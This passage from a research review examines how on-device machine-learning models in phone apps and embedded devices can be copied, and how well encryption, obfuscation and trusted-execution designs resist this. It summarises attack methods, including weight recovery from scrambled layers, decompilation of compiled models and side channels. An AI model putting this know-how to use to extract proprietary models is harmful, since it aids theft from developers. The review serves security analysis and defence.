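Apps commonly shared models, as with the liveness detector found in 81 apps. In Sun and colleagues' sample, only 22% of the encrypted models were unique to one app. The share unique to one app was 75% on Google Play and 19% on 360 Mobile Assistant, where commercial kits were common. Of SenseTime's encrypted models, 82% appeared in several apps.

The 18 successful extractions affected 347 apps, or two-fifths of the 866 that used encryption. The researchers inferred this number from apps with the same models and protection, and did not run all 347. Adding the 602 apps with no encryption gives 949 of 1,468, or 65%, whose models a moderately skilled person could have copied around 2020. That is a minimum, since the team tried fewer than a tenth of the encrypted apps.

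### iPhones, language models and embedded devices

All of these counts cover Android. On iPhones, Huang, Zheng and colleagues describe work by Hu and colleagues, who extracted models from apps and then used the Android versions of the same apps to work out how to fool the models. The fullest numbers for Apple are for models it ships with its own software. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* covers 1,137 model files and parts of models, taken mainly from system software that anyone can download, so a copier would not need a phone. The researchers could read learned weights in 368 of them, about a third.

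That third is uncertain. The researchers tested only a sample of each weight file, and 43 of the 281 files that passed did so only because every value in the sample was the same. Excluding them reduces the readable weights from about 370 MiB to 177 MiB. The count also includes a separate copy for each platform, and many of these are the same model. For example, 84 of the 100 compiled models on Apple TV had an identical counterpart in Apple's other system software. Some of the remaining two-thirds may also be unencrypted, because the test recognises only certain formats. The researchers converted 155 compiled models, previously closed to ordinary developer software, into a form it could run. They reported a crash and two leaks of internal details to Apple, which declined to treat them as security flaws. They did not include the readable weights in those reports.

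None of these surveys counts language models. *FlexServe* (2026), a paper on running language models securely on phones, states that developers are increasingly building them into apps, sometimes with several on one device, each tuned to a narrow task such as financial analysis, but it gives no count. *TZ-LLM* argues that language models need protection because most mobile apps leave their models completely unprotected, citing Sun and colleagues. But Sun and colleagues put the share of such apps at 41%, and their survey predates phones running language models of this kind.

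The survey methods would also miss many language models, because a file of several gigabytes usually reaches the phone after installation, and a researcher who only unpacks the app will not see it. Copying some of these models would harm no one. The word game in *Less Is More*, for example, runs language models that its developer downloaded for free. Theft matters for privately fine-tuned models, like the psychiatric models described earlier, and their number is unknown.

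There is even less evidence for embedded devices. Tsiatsikas and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed work from 2019 to 2025 and found 17 papers on attacks that met their standards. Four concern model theft. Two of those are the surveys by Nayan and colleagues and by Ren and colleagues, and the other two test ways of rebuilding a model from the form in which it ships, on 18 and 244 models. None of the 17 measures how many cameras, cars or sensors in use hold a readable model. Such a survey is much harder to carry out than one of phone apps, because device makers rarely publish their firmware in one place the way app stores publish apps.

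### How many have been taken

Researchers did most of the recorded copying of deployed models. They have copied thousands of plaintext models and a few dozen encrypted ones. None of them names a company that shipped another company's stolen weights.

The closest thing to evidence that anyone has taken a model is the 60 shared licence keys that Sun and colleagues found. In one passage they write that different companies share a licence, with one licence serving 12 companies, but in another they write that different apps share a licence, and the same example serves 12 apps. One company can publish several apps, so there may have been no misuse if the second description is right. Even if the first is right, a shared key does not give anyone the model's weights.

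Finding the same model file in several apps does not prove theft either. Most of the 81 apps that carried the same SenseTime liveness detector presumably came from paying customers. SenseTime could check by comparing the list of apps with its customer records, but outside researchers cannot, and none of the studies reports that a vendor has done so.

The lack of known cases is also weak evidence that theft is rare. A company that steals a model can encrypt it before shipping it, which *THEMIS* gives as one reason owners often cannot inspect a suspect copy. A fraudster who copies a face-check model to practise fooling it has no reason to publish anything. Occasionally an owner spots a suspected copy in a rival's product and sues, as happened over a visual effect from the Chinese video app Douyin. But there is no sound basis for estimating the theft rate, and the exposure figures cannot be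 used as an estimate because they count models that could be copied. A vendor that needs a number would do better to look for its own models in other companies' apps, starting with companies that have never bought a licence.

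## What do encryption and obfuscation buy?

The easiest way to steal a model is to copy a readable one out of an app package, and vendors have two fairly cheap defences against this. Encryption makes the file useless without a key. Obfuscation keeps the model working but makes it hard to understand or reuse. Neither needs secure hardware or a change to training, so a vendor can add both to a finished model.

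### From the vendor to the processor

Suppose a vendor encrypts the weights W with a secret key K before shipping them:

C = E(K, W)

The app package then contains only C. When the app needs the model, the device reverses the step with the same key:

W = D(K, C)

A standard cipher such as AES allows at least 2¹²⁸ possible keys, far too many to guess, so people who copy models try to get the key or the decrypted weights instead.

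The device needs the key to decrypt the model. A developer can build the key into the app, which works offline, but anyone who studies the app's code closely enough can find it. The app can instead fetch the key from a server, which can first check the device's licence and refuse suspicious requests, but this requires a connection at least once. The phone may then be able to keep the key in protected hardware, where apps can use it without reading it.

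The licence check before decryption controls whether the software runs, but it doesn't protect the weights once it has passed. An ordinary processor calculates with the real values of W, so those values must be in memory while the model runs. Nayan and colleagues note that attackers count on the app eventually having to load a plaintext copy, however many times the developer encrypts the model. Giving every phone a different key doesn't help, because each phone's copy decrypts to the same W.

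Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate directly on encrypted numbers, would in principle remove this weakness. But in *DynaMO*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider such cryptographic methods hard to use on phones because they need so much computation.

Encryption protects a model during delivery and storage, so someone who downloads thousands of app packages can no longer extract the models automatically. They have to install each app, get the relevant feature to run and capture the weights from memory. Sun and colleagues often couldn't get the feature to run.

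### What the platforms offer

Apple has let app developers encrypt their models since 2020. Its development tools create a key, Apple's servers store it, and the app fetches it when it first loads the model. Developers don't have to run their own server to deliver keys. However, the system decrypts the model in memory, so the weights are still in plaintext during use.

Samsung's security platform, Knox, also supports model encryption. Nayan and colleagues list it among seven tools that protect a whole model file, and they got all seven to work. Four use encryption, and the other three convert the model into a different form. Google's Play for On-device AI can leave a model out of an app's first download, but the file still ends up on the phone.

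Apple protects the models in its own system software mainly against alteration. It keeps them on a part of storage that it signs and the device verifies at startup. Verification does not hide the files, and its protection against alteration has limits. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* describes a test on a virtual iPhone whose protections the researchers had deliberately weakened. Changing 16 bytes of one model's weights changed its answer on seven of eight test inputs, and the researchers saw no check on the file while the model was running. An attacker would need deep control of a real phone to do the same.

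### Disguising the model file

Converting a model for use on phones disguises it a little, even if the developer doesn't intend it. Google's mobile format, for example, leaves out the functions for calculating gradients, which measure how a model's output responds to small changes in its weights or inputs. Without gradients, someone who copies the file can run the model but cannot easily train it further or find the smallest change to a photograph that would make the model misclassify it.

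In *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to convert 244 models from Google Play apps back into a form that supports gradients. Existing software converted 16 of them, while their own converted 226 (92.6%) and failed on 18 that used custom operations. On nine models tested with real images, the converted versions' accuracy was within 1.4 percentage points of the originals'.

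They also used the converted models to make altered images that would fool the originals. In their headline result, these images succeeded 89% of the time even though their changes were a hundred times smaller than those in images made with a similar public model, which succeeded 10% of the time. That result comes from the most favourable of the nine models, and changes that small fooled four of the others less than 3% of the time. The advantage held for all nine when both methods could make the larger changes, with success rates above 96% for the converted models and between 2% and 41% for the public ones.

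Developers can also disguise a model on purpose. Zhou, Grundy and colleagues (2023), in *ModelObfuscator*, combined five techniques for Google's format:

- Renaming gives every layer a random name, so that two layers of the same type no longer look alike.
- Parameter hiding moves the weights out of the model file and into the compiled code that runs it.
- False shapes misstate the size of each layer's output.
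- False shortcuts add connections between layers that the software ignores.
- Decoy layers take part in the model's structure but have no effect on its answers.

The app must include a modified copy of Google's software that can run the disguised model. On ten models, the disguise left the answers unchanged and added about 1% to running time and 20% to memory use. The model files shrank to a few kilobytes, but the software grew by more than the files had shrunk. For a 66 MB model that estimates depth in photographs, the total size increased by about 60 MB. Across the ten models, the increase was 94% of the models' original size, so hiding a model this way takes roughly as much extra storage as a second copy would. That may be acceptable for a 5 MB image classifier, but probably not for a language model of several gigabytes.

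The disguise worked against the automatic tools the researchers tried. Three standard converters could each read nine or ten of the ten unprotected models and none of the disguised ones. Another method, searching for a similar public model, found a match for eight of the ten originals. Hiding the weights alone cut that to two, while each of the other techniques alone left it at eight. Using all five techniques together cut it to none. The researchers acknowledged that someone could still analyse the modified software, but expected this to take considerable manual effort.

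### Watching a disguised model run

Mingyi Zhou, who led that work, also led the 2024 study *DynaMO*, which showed that the manual effort could largely be automated. Its software observes a disguised model while it runs and records the weights as they are used in calculations. On the same ten models, it recovered 98.76% of the weights and told decoys from real layers 99.89% of the time, taking 5 to 20 minutes per model.

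The random names did little to stop this software because each name still had to lead the phone to the right code, which still had to load the true weights. Zhou and colleagues argue that the MindSpore toolkit has the same problem. It scrambles a model's calculation until the app supplies a secret value, so a copier can find that value by examining the app.

*DynaMO* therefore includes a new defence, which aims to keep the true weights out of memory altogether. Take the layer h = ReLU(Wx + b), followed by a layer that calculates y = Vh + c. The developer picks a positive number a and stores aW, ab and V/a in place of W, b and V. Then:

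ReLU(aWx + ab) = ah

(V/a)(ah) + c = Vh + c = y

The final answer is the same, but neither W nor V is ever in memory. *DynaMO* chooses such pairs of layers at random, and the two need not be neighbours. It also uses the decoys for some of the rescaling, so removing one spoils the model's answers. Many models on phones use a version of ReLU that also cuts off large values. For these, the method keeps a below 1 and adds a decoy that reverses the scaling and applies the cut-off again.

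| Average over ten models | Unprotected | *ModelObfuscator* | *DynaMO* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per 1,000 inputs, phone | 73.9 | 74.3 | 74.8 |
| Seconds per 1,000 inputs, workstation | 100.9 | 103.7 | 104.9 |
| Memory, MB | 58.4 | 72.8 | 74.8 |
| Original weights recovered | not tested | 98.76% | 52.52% |

The new defence adds little more overhead than the older one. Against the new defence, the recovery software identified only 0.5% of the decoys, and about half of the weights it recorded no longer matched the originals.

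That result is weak evidence that a copier cannot use the rescaled weights. The equations above show that they produce the same answers as the originals, so a copier who took every layer unchanged, decoys included, would have a slightly slower model that worked just as well. Zhou and colleagues measured how closely the recovered weights and layers matched the originals, but did not test whether a copy built from the rescaled ones would run. Rescaling should still make it harder to tell which public model the weights came from.

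Researchers continue to build on renaming. *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (2026) renames a model's operations, disguises its architecture and builds a matching version of the software that runs it. Any such scheme has to ship this software with the model, so an attacker who can watch the software run has the same access the *DynaMO* team had.

### Turning the model into program code

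A developer can also replace the model file with a program. *Model-less Is the Best Model* (2024) describes a system that looks up the source code for each operation in a model and generates a program that does the same calculations. Deep-learning compilers also turn whole models into machine code, mainly to make them run faster. In both cases, someone trying to copy the model finds a program instead of a labelled list of layers and weights.

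Researchers have reversed this step too. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite a 2024 study that reported 99% recovery from 18 compiled models. They classify the study as architecture extraction, so it may not have recovered 99% of the weights.

*NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reports rebuilding models from 96 compiled programs, made from 12 models with two compilers. In 88 of the programs the weights were stored at full precision, and after some corrections the rebuilt models were nearly identical to the originals. The other eight used compressed, low-precision weights, and their rebuilt models agreed with the originals on 72% of test images on average, with a low of 26.4%. These eight are the better guide to phones, where developers usually compress models. Compiling a compressed model therefore offers some extra protection but falls well short of keeping it secret. By comparison, a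 model trained from scratch on the same 5,000 images that the researchers used for recovery agreed with the original at most 0.6% of the time.

The study covers only image models. Li and colleagues know of no mature way to compile a language model into a single program for a small device, and the software that runs language models usually keeps the weights in a separate file. For language models, encryption is currently more practical than obfuscation.

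### How AI changes the labour

The hardest part of reading a compiled model is working out what each piece of machine code does. Earlier tools used a separate classifier for each compiler version. Li and colleagues retested the strongest of these tools and found that 58% of its training data for one compiler also appeared in its test data. Without the overlap, its average accuracy fell to between 55% and 80%, depending on the compiler and its settings. They replaced the classifier with a general-purpose language model, which identified operations from a translation of the machine code with about 99% accuracy for one compiler and 98% for the other.

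The new method took between 41 seconds and about five minutes per model for the timed steps, compared with between a minute and a half and 72 minutes for the older tool. These are computer times and do not measure how many hours of skilled work the language model saved. People still had to check code by hand because about half of the recognition errors were irregular.

The researchers mainly used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. A smaller version identified only about a third of the operations from one compiler, so the results depend heavily on the quality of the language model. Language models have improved considerably since then, and someone copying a model in 2026 could probably automate more of the work than this experiment did.

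Developers could respond by also obfuscating the compiled program. Li and colleagues expect this would defeat their method, but standard compilers do not offer such obfuscation, and it may make the model slower or less accurate.

### What timing and power reveal

A program's running time and power use depend on the calculations it performs, even if its code is perfectly disguised. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe an attack that identifies a model's architecture from how long each operation takes on a phone's graphics chip. It was 97.2% accurate even when the developer had hidden the operations' names. Huang, Zheng and colleagues describe a similar attack that infers the architecture from a device's power use, without adding any code to the device.

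These attacks mostly reveal a model's architecture rather than its weights, but knowing the architecture makes it easier to clone the model through queries. In one study that Tsiatsikas and colleagues review, information leaked through a processor's memory cache made extraction up to 5.8 times as effective as extraction without it. *DynaMO* warns that its defence may not stop such attacks, because a disguised model uses resources in much the same pattern as the original.

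### How long the delay lasts

Encryption and obfuscation raise C, the copier's cost in the earlier formula for what theft is worth. How much they raise it depends on whether the copier already has software to get past them. The *NeuroDeX* software runs to about 9,000 lines of code, so writing something similar would be a serious project for a copier who wants only one model. A copier who already has such software can often process the next model in minutes. Changing the random names with each release would add little, because the *DynaMO* team's software handled random names automatically.

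Encryption and obfuscation help vendors most against people who would take a model only if it were easy, such as a small developer looking for a free gesture detector. A custom format or an unfamiliar decryption method can also delay skilled researchers, as it did in some of the tests described earlier. A fraudster who wants one bank's face check needs to succeed only once, on a phone they own, and can spend weeks on it. Encryption and obfuscation only delay that person, and how much the delay helps depends on whether the vendor replaces the model before the fraudster finishes copying it.

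## Can secure hardware keep the weights secret?

Encryption alone leaves a model's weights exposed while the model runs. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can protect them by decrypting and using them inside its own protected memory. But phone makers built TEEs for small jobs such as managing keys, not for running neural networks. Researchers have spent years trying to protect large models with small TEEs, and others have broken many of the resulting defenses.

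### Isolated memory and the key

The usual TEE on phones is TrustZone, which comes with Arm processors. It splits the processor's work between a "normal world", which runs apps and the ordinary operating system, and a "secure world", which runs a few trusted programs under a separate small operating system. A memory controller blocks the normal world from memory regions reserved as secure. It also controls which other chips may read those regions, so an attacker cannot use the graphics chip to copy them out. The processor switches between the two worlds only through a small, highly privileged program called the secure monitor.

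Secure memory helps only if the model arrives there encrypted and nobody outside the TEE has the key. The usual way to deliver the key is remote attestation, which *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao et al., 2025) describes for SGX, Intel's TEE for PCs and servers. The TEE produces a signed report on the software running inside it. The vendor's server checks the report and, if it is satisfactory, authorises the TEE to receive the model and establishes a secret key with it. The device downloads the encrypted model in the ordinary way, and the TEE decrypts it inside secure memory.

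Attestation needs a connection at least once, which some embedded devices don't have when they start up. In *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs*, Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues (2026) instead store a key in the device's fuses, write-once memory that only the TEE can read. The vendor encrypts the model with a matching key, so the device can work offline. This suits a company that makes its own cameras or robots, because whoever sets up the device has to install the key and sign the secure software. An app developer can't do that on a customer's phone.

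### Why developers split the model

The development board that Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) used for *ShadowNet* had 14 MB of secure memory for trusted programs. AlexNet, one of the image models they wanted to protect, takes up 242 MB. A device maker can reserve more secure memory, but the rest of the phone then permanently loses that memory.

Language models make the problem much worse because they need so much memory. According to *TZ-LLM*, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights needs about 8.4 GB at eight bits per weight, including working data, and phones have at most 24 GB. TrustZone can also protect only a few contiguous regions of memory. To give the TEE 8 GB temporarily, a phone must first move other data out of the way, which can take more than four seconds.

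A TEE on a phone also usually has no access to the graphics chip or the neural processor, a chip designed to run machine-learning models. On the test board in *TZ-LLM*, the ordinary processor needed 164 seconds to read a prompt of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the neural processor was 12.5 times as fast. Nvidia's recent server chips have TEEs, but phones and laptops don't have those chips.

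Most designs therefore partition the work, keeping a small part inside the TEE and sending the rest to a faster chip whose memory the device's owner can read.

### Keeping a few layers inside

*DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020) placed selected layers of a model in TrustZone and ran the others outside it. Oesch and colleagues note that this reduced the risk of membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. But someone stealing the model can read every layer outside TrustZone and only has to replace the missing ones.

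Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, measured how hard it is to copy a model when secure hardware hides only some of its weights. They assumed that the owner had fine-tuned a public model and that the copier could identify and download that public model. The copier filled in the missing weights from the public model, then trained the result on the protected model's answers, using a number of queries less than 1% of the size of the training set.

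When only the last layer was hidden, as in DarkneTZ, a stolen copy of one ten-category image classifier was 87.55% accurate. The copy was 95.91% accurate when the attacker could read the whole model, and 19.88% accurate when the attacker could read none of its weights.

Hiding more layers improved protection only gradually. The TEE had to do 82% of the calculation on average before the copier did no better than against a fully hidden model, and the share ranged from 37% to 100% depending on the model and dataset. Zhang and colleagues found no rule for predicting the right share. A developer who tests every option may find that partitioning offers little gain in speed.

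### Scrambling the layers outside

ShadowNet hides part of every layer instead of hiding a few layers completely. Linear steps, such as Wx + b, account for about 95% of the weights and 99% of the running time in MobileNets, a family of image models for phones. ShadowNet runs a scrambled version of these steps outside the TEE and keeps the rest inside.

A layer with two neurons is enough to show the basic trick. As before, the layer calculates h = ReLU(Wx + b), and the next one calculates y = Vh + c. Let P be a matrix that changes the order of the neurons and D one that multiplies each by its own positive number. Oesch and colleagues set out the replacement:

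W' = DPW

b' = DPb

V' = VPᵀD⁻¹

Suppose the first neuron has weights (1, 2) and bias 1, and the second has weights (3, −1) and bias 0. The next layer has V = (2, 1) and c = 0. For the input (1, 1), the neurons give 4 and 2, so the output is 2 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 10.

Now swap the neurons, then multiply the new first one by 5 and the new second one by 2.

| | Original | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| First row of weights, bias | (1, 2), 1 | (15, −5), 0 |
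| Second row of weights, bias | (3, −1), 0 | (2, 4), 2 |
| Next layer | (2, 1) | (0.2, 1) |
| Neurons for input (1, 1) | 4 and 2 | 10 and 8 |
| Output | 10 | 10 |

The output stays the same for every input, because the scrambled neurons give h' = DPh and V'h' = VPᵀD⁻¹DPh = Vh.

Like the rescaling in *DynaMO*, this trick doesn't by itself stop someone from copying all the scrambled weights and running them. A partitioned design therefore keeps P and D inside the TEE. The graphics chip multiplies by W' and returns the result, and the TEE restores the order and scale before applying ReLU. If each layer has its own secret P and D, the layers outside the TEE no longer fit together, and running a copy of them unchanged produces nonsense.

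ShadowNet also adds random numbers to each group of weights. If w is one such group (a filter), the graphics chip receives

ŵ = λw + f

where λ is a secret multiplier and f is a random filter. The chip also receives the random filters themselves, shuffled among the others, and applies them to the input. The TEE knows which is which, so it can subtract the effect of f and divide by λ. In the standard setting, the scrambled layer has 20% more filters than the original.

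The protection made the models 1.6 to 3.2 times as slow on the board's main processor. A demonstration app slowed from six images a second to 2.5. Using the graphics chip recovered little of the lost speed, because the work kept passing back and forth between the chip and the TEE.

### How a public model undoes the scrambling

Suppose the owner in the two-neuron example had fine-tuned a public model whose rows were (1.1, 1.9) and (2.9, −1.2). Fine-tuning often changes weights only slightly, so each private row still points in nearly the same direction as its public original. Multiplying a row by a positive number or reordering the rows doesn't change that direction.

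Cosine similarity measures how closely two rows agree in direction, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. The scrambled row (15, −5) scores 0.998 against the second public row and 0.20 against the first. The row (2, 4) scores 0.998 against the first and 0.07 against the second, so comparing the rows reveals their original order.

An attacker can then estimate the multipliers by comparing the rows' lengths. The scrambled rows are 5.04 and 2.04 times as long as their public counterparts, close to the true multipliers of 5 and 2. Dividing the scrambled rows by these estimates gives (2.98, −0.99) and (0.98, 1.96), within 2% of the private rows. In a real model, each row has hundreds of numbers, so two unrelated rows are very unlikely to point the same way by chance.

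ShadowNet's random filters did not prevent this. Zhang and colleagues used the public model to recover 95% of ShadowNet's scrambled weights. The table below gives the accuracy of their stolen copies of ResNet18, a standard image model, on tasks with 10 and 100 categories. The last column compares each copy with one made when the whole model was inside the TEE, averaged over 12 combinations of model and dataset.

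| Protection | Ten categories | Hundred categories | Average, relative to whole model in TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.91% | 81.63% | 4.28× |
| DarkneTZ | 87.55% | 70.11% | 3.92× |
| ShadowNet | 91.58% | 78.51% | 4.28× |
| TEESlice | 31.40% | 10.90% | 1.23× |
| Whole model in TEE | 19.88% | 15.41% | 1.00× |

On average, the models were no safer with ShadowNet than with no protection. Sun and colleagues had proved that an attacker who sees the scrambled filters cannot tell which of the possible originals is the real one. The proof does not cover an attacker who also has the public model the developer started from, which makes one of those originals far more plausible than the others. The app surveys showed that many developers do start from public models.

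### Separating the private part before training

Zhang and colleagues designed TEESlice, which also appears in the table. They attribute the failures to fine-tuning the whole model before dividing it, which spreads private information through all the weights. TEESlice leaves the public model's weights unchanged and trains small extra layers, called slices, that connect to it. The public model's linear layers run on the graphics chip, and the slices stay in the TEE. The copier can read the weights outside the TEE but could have downloaded them anyway.

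The training starts with many slices and removes the least important ones, stopping before accuracy falls more than 1% below the original model's. The slices and the other steps inside the TEE made up about 5% of the calculation on average. Accuracy mostly held up, though ResNet18's fell from 79.94% to 76.79% on the hundred-category task.

The TEE also has to hide the data that passes between the slices and the public layers, because a copier could use it to work out what the slices do. It adds a fresh random number r to each value h before sending it out. The graphics chip calculates g(h + r), where g is the linear layer, and the TEE subtracts g(r), which someone has worked out beforehand:

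g(h + r) − g(r) = g(h)

On a desktop PC, models with this protection took 1.4 to 12 times as long to run as unprotected ones. Running everything inside the TEE took 37 to 76 times as long. These times exclude the work of preparing g(r), which the device or the vendor must repeat for each use. Repeating this work may be fine for an app that checks a face once a day but is harder for a camera that runs continuously.

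The copies of TEESlice models were slightly better on average than the copies made with the whole model hidden. In another test with up to 30,000 queries, Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between the two. They also assumed that the model returns only a label, such as "cat", and not its confidence in each category.

TEESlice is the only one of these partitioned designs in which the weights outside the secure hardware are public from the start, so they contain nothing private to unscramble. Its main drawback is that the owner has to train the model for this design. A vendor with a finished model would have to retrain it, and some vendors may not have built on a public model.

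### Hiding the direction of the weights

Other researchers went back to scrambling, which works on a finished model. The GroupCover paper presents an attack that uses the similarity between public and private weights, and a defence for image models that blends weights so that they mask one another. In *MirageNet*, Zheng, Li and Ding (2026) consider GroupCover too slow for practical use. They give conflicting verdicts on its security, writing that it offers the best balance among full scrambling schemes but rating its security low in their comparison table.

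TransLinkGuard (2024) applies the reordering step to language models. Neighbouring layers use different secret orders, and the TEE rearranges the data between them. Someone who copies the weights stored outside the TEE gets a broken model, but the numbers in each row or column stay together, so the directions of these vectors don't change.

In *Game of Arrows* (2025), Wang and colleagues showed that five such lightweight defences preserve direction, and they built an attack that uses it. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, describe the defence that Wang's group then proposed, called ArrowCloak. It gives the graphics chip

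w̄ᵢ = pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv

in place of each column of weights wᵢ. The multipliers pᵢ and qᵢ differ from column to column, but v is a single secret column that the whole layer shares. ArrowCloak then shuffles the columns. Adding v turns each column away from its original direction, and the attack from *Game of Arrows* did little better against it than having no weights at all. Because there is only one v per layer, the TEE can remove its effect cheaply.

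Wang's group also argued that recovering the weights would be as hard as learning with errors, a mathematical problem that underlies much of modern cryptography. Liu and colleagues found that the argument runs in the wrong direction. A proof would have to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve learning with errors, but Wang's group had only rewritten ArrowCloak's equation to resemble that problem. The weights also lack the randomness that the problem requires.

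In August 2026 Liu and colleagues attacked ArrowCloak itself, because the flaw in its proof did not show that the defence was weak. The masks added to a layer all point in the same direction, which makes that direction stand out in the exposed weights. The researchers could estimate it to within 0.032 degrees and remove it. In BERT, an older language model whose columns have 768 numbers, this leaves 767 dimensions, which is plenty to match each column to its public original.

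The attack needed only the public model and the scrambled weights, with no queries or training data. It matched between 99.92% and 100% of the columns in six tests. The recovered BERT classified the sentiment of film reviews with 91.86% accuracy, against 91.63% for the original, and the two agreed on 99.54% of the answers. The copy of an image classifier was 1.59 percentage points less accurate than its original. Attacking all of BERT took 11.5 seconds on a machine with a workstation graphics card.

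An owner could add several secret directions instead of one. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT:

| Secret directions per layer | Copy agrees with original | TEE's extra arithmetic, as a share of running all protected layers inside |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 128 | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 48.05% | 100% |

The task has two possible answers, so 48% agreement is no better than guessing, and the copy is useless. But by then the trusted execution environment (TEE) is doing as much arithmetic as it would if it ran all the protected layers itself, so there is no reason to send anything outside it.

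### Why cheap masks leak

This result reflects a general problem. The TEE could hide a weight matrix W completely by adding a matrix R of independent random numbers. But to recover XW from the masked result, it would have to calculate XR for each input X, which takes as much work as calculating XW directly. A mask saves work only if it has structure that makes it easy to remove, and a copier can look for the same structure.

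Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, made this point systematically in September 2026. (Their lead author is not the Zhou behind *DynaMO*.) They showed that the weight scrambling in seven published designs uses only four operations. These are changing a few entries, adding a mask built from a few directions, rescaling columns and reordering them. Any combination reduces to one formula:

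W̃ = (W + S + L)DΠ

S is the matrix of changed entries, L is the mask built from a few directions, D is the rescaling and Π is the reordering. None of the four hides the direction of the columns, so the group could build one attack for all of them. The attack uses the public model, a small amount of labelled data and several scrambled versions of the same weights. Some designs change their secrets regularly to limit what an attacker can learn, but each change gives the attacker another version to compare.

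The group tried the attack on ten combinations of model and task, including language models with up to 1.5 billion weights. The table below includes TSQP and LoRO, two other designs from 2025.

| Design | How it disguises the weights | Accuracy of the scrambled weights used as a starting point | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSQP | Rescaling | 40.46% | 90.53% |
| TransLinkGuard | Reordering | 41.04% | 90.59% |
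| LoRO | Mask from a few directions | 41.07% | 90.63% |
| ArrowCloak | Shared mask, rescaling and reordering | 40.97% | 90.33% |

A copier with the unprotected weights reached 91.11%, and one with only the public model and the labelled data reached 62.51%. A naive copier therefore does worse with the scrambled weights than without them, which explains how these designs passed simple tests. The group tested only the scrambling methods, not the complete systems, and ran each combination once. But the four results are so close to the unprotected figure that more runs would probably not change the conclusion.

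Zhou and colleagues then proposed a defence that blends columns in pairs and also mixes the rows. Against it, their attack averaged 62.23%, about the same as having no private weights. Some information still leaked on one sentiment task, where the copy of a small Qwen model reached 66.94%, against 51.17% without the weights. The group didn't adapt its attack to the new defence and explicitly makes no claim of general security. ArrowCloak looked equally strong against the attack that inspired it, but was broken about a year later.

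These designs are also slow. In the group's prototype, one block of BERT protected by ArrowCloak took 923 milliseconds. The graphics chip's work took about 6 of those, and nearly all the rest was spent moving data to and from the TEE and unscrambling it. BERT has 12 such blocks, so a single input would take about 11 seconds. A commercial version would be faster, because the prototype used slow software connections, but it would still have to move data between the TEE and the graphics chip. *TZ-LLM* adds that most scrambling methods do not work with compressed weights, which phones rely on. TSQP is an exception, but it needs special training.

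### Fewer crossings, or the whole model inside

Amulet reduces traffic between the TEE and the graphics chip to two transfers per use, however many layers the model has. The TEE scrambles the entire model once, in advance, and places it in ordinary memory. For each use, it disguises the input, has the graphics chip run the whole scrambled model, and restores the output.

Scrambling the weights only once also allows stronger masks. Amulet multiplies each weight matrix on both sides by matrices of random numbers, which would take far too much computation to undo inside the TEE at every layer. The steps between the linear layers, such as ReLU, also have to run in scrambled form, so Amulet rewrites them as larger matrix calculations. Mao and colleagues report that Amulet takes 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as an unprotected model, but is 8 to 9 times as fast as running everything in the TEE. They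 also give a proof that the scrambled model reveals nothing about the original weights. ShadowNet had a proof too, and outside researchers need to examine Amulet's as closely as they did ShadowNet's.

MirageNet is a partitioned design for image models. It subtracts a secret combination of random filters from each of the model's real filters, shuffles the results and adds decoys. Zheng and colleagues report that a similarity-based attack did no better than guessing. But in the efficient version, every filter in a layer has the same combination subtracted. This resembles the shared mask in ArrowCloak, so an attack that looks for shared structure would be a much better test. They also claim a 16% saving in overhead, but the figure is unreliable because the abstract still contains a template note to insert the real value.

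*TZ-LLM* avoids scrambling by bringing the neural processor into the secure world when the protected model needs it. The ordinary driver for that chip has about 60,000 lines of code, and putting all of it in the TEE would add many possible flaws. The secure driver in *TZ-LLM* has about 1,000 lines and only starts the protected jobs. The ordinary driver still handles scheduling and power management.

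The system also borrows memory from the phone only while the model is in use. A simple version would delay the first word of an answer by 11.6 seconds, because the phone has to free the memory, then load and decrypt the weights. A language model uses its weights in a predictable order, so *TZ-LLM* starts calculating with the first layers while the later ones are still loading.

| Design | What runs outside the TEE's protection | Time compared with an unprotected model |
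|---|---|---|
| ShadowNet | Scrambled linear layers | 1.6 to 3.2 times |
| TEESlice | Linear layers of a public model | 1.4 to 12 times |
| Amulet | The whole model, scrambled | 2.8 to 4.8 times |
| *TZ-LLM* | None of the model | 1.05 to 1.28 times for the first word, with later words up to 5% slower |

The tests used different models and hardware, so small differences in the table mean little, but the gap between *TZ-LLM* and the others is large enough to matter. *TZ-LLM* is also the only one of the four designs that leaves no weights outside the secure hardware for a copier to study. But it relies on changes to the phone's operating system, its secure software and the driver for one particular chip. Google, Apple or a phone maker could make these changes, but an app developer would have to wait for them to do it.

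Small models can run entirely inside the TEE without special drivers. Vandenberghe and colleagues ran image models in TrustZone on an Nvidia robotics board and report that inference took 6% longer. Their method also lets developers use existing models without rewriting them for the TEE, with 22% overhead compared with hand-adapted software. The secure operating system they used runs each program on a single thread and cannot use the neural processor, so the approach suits a liveness detector of a few hundred kilobytes much better than a language model.

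### Attacks these designs leave out

The designs above mainly address an attacker who controls the phone's software (A2 in the profiles from the first section), not one who opens the phone and measures it (A3). ShadowNet, TEESlice, TZ-LLM and the studies that broke ArrowCloak all exclude side channels, which are leaks through timing, power use or electromagnetic emissions. MirageNet assumes a perfect TEE. TZ-LLM also excludes physical attacks on memory because TrustZone does not encrypt it, so someone who can read the memory chip directly could find the weights.

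None of the designs stops someone from cloning a model by querying it, either. The figures for a "fully hidden" model in the tables above come from copiers with very few queries or very little data, and a copier with more of either would do better.

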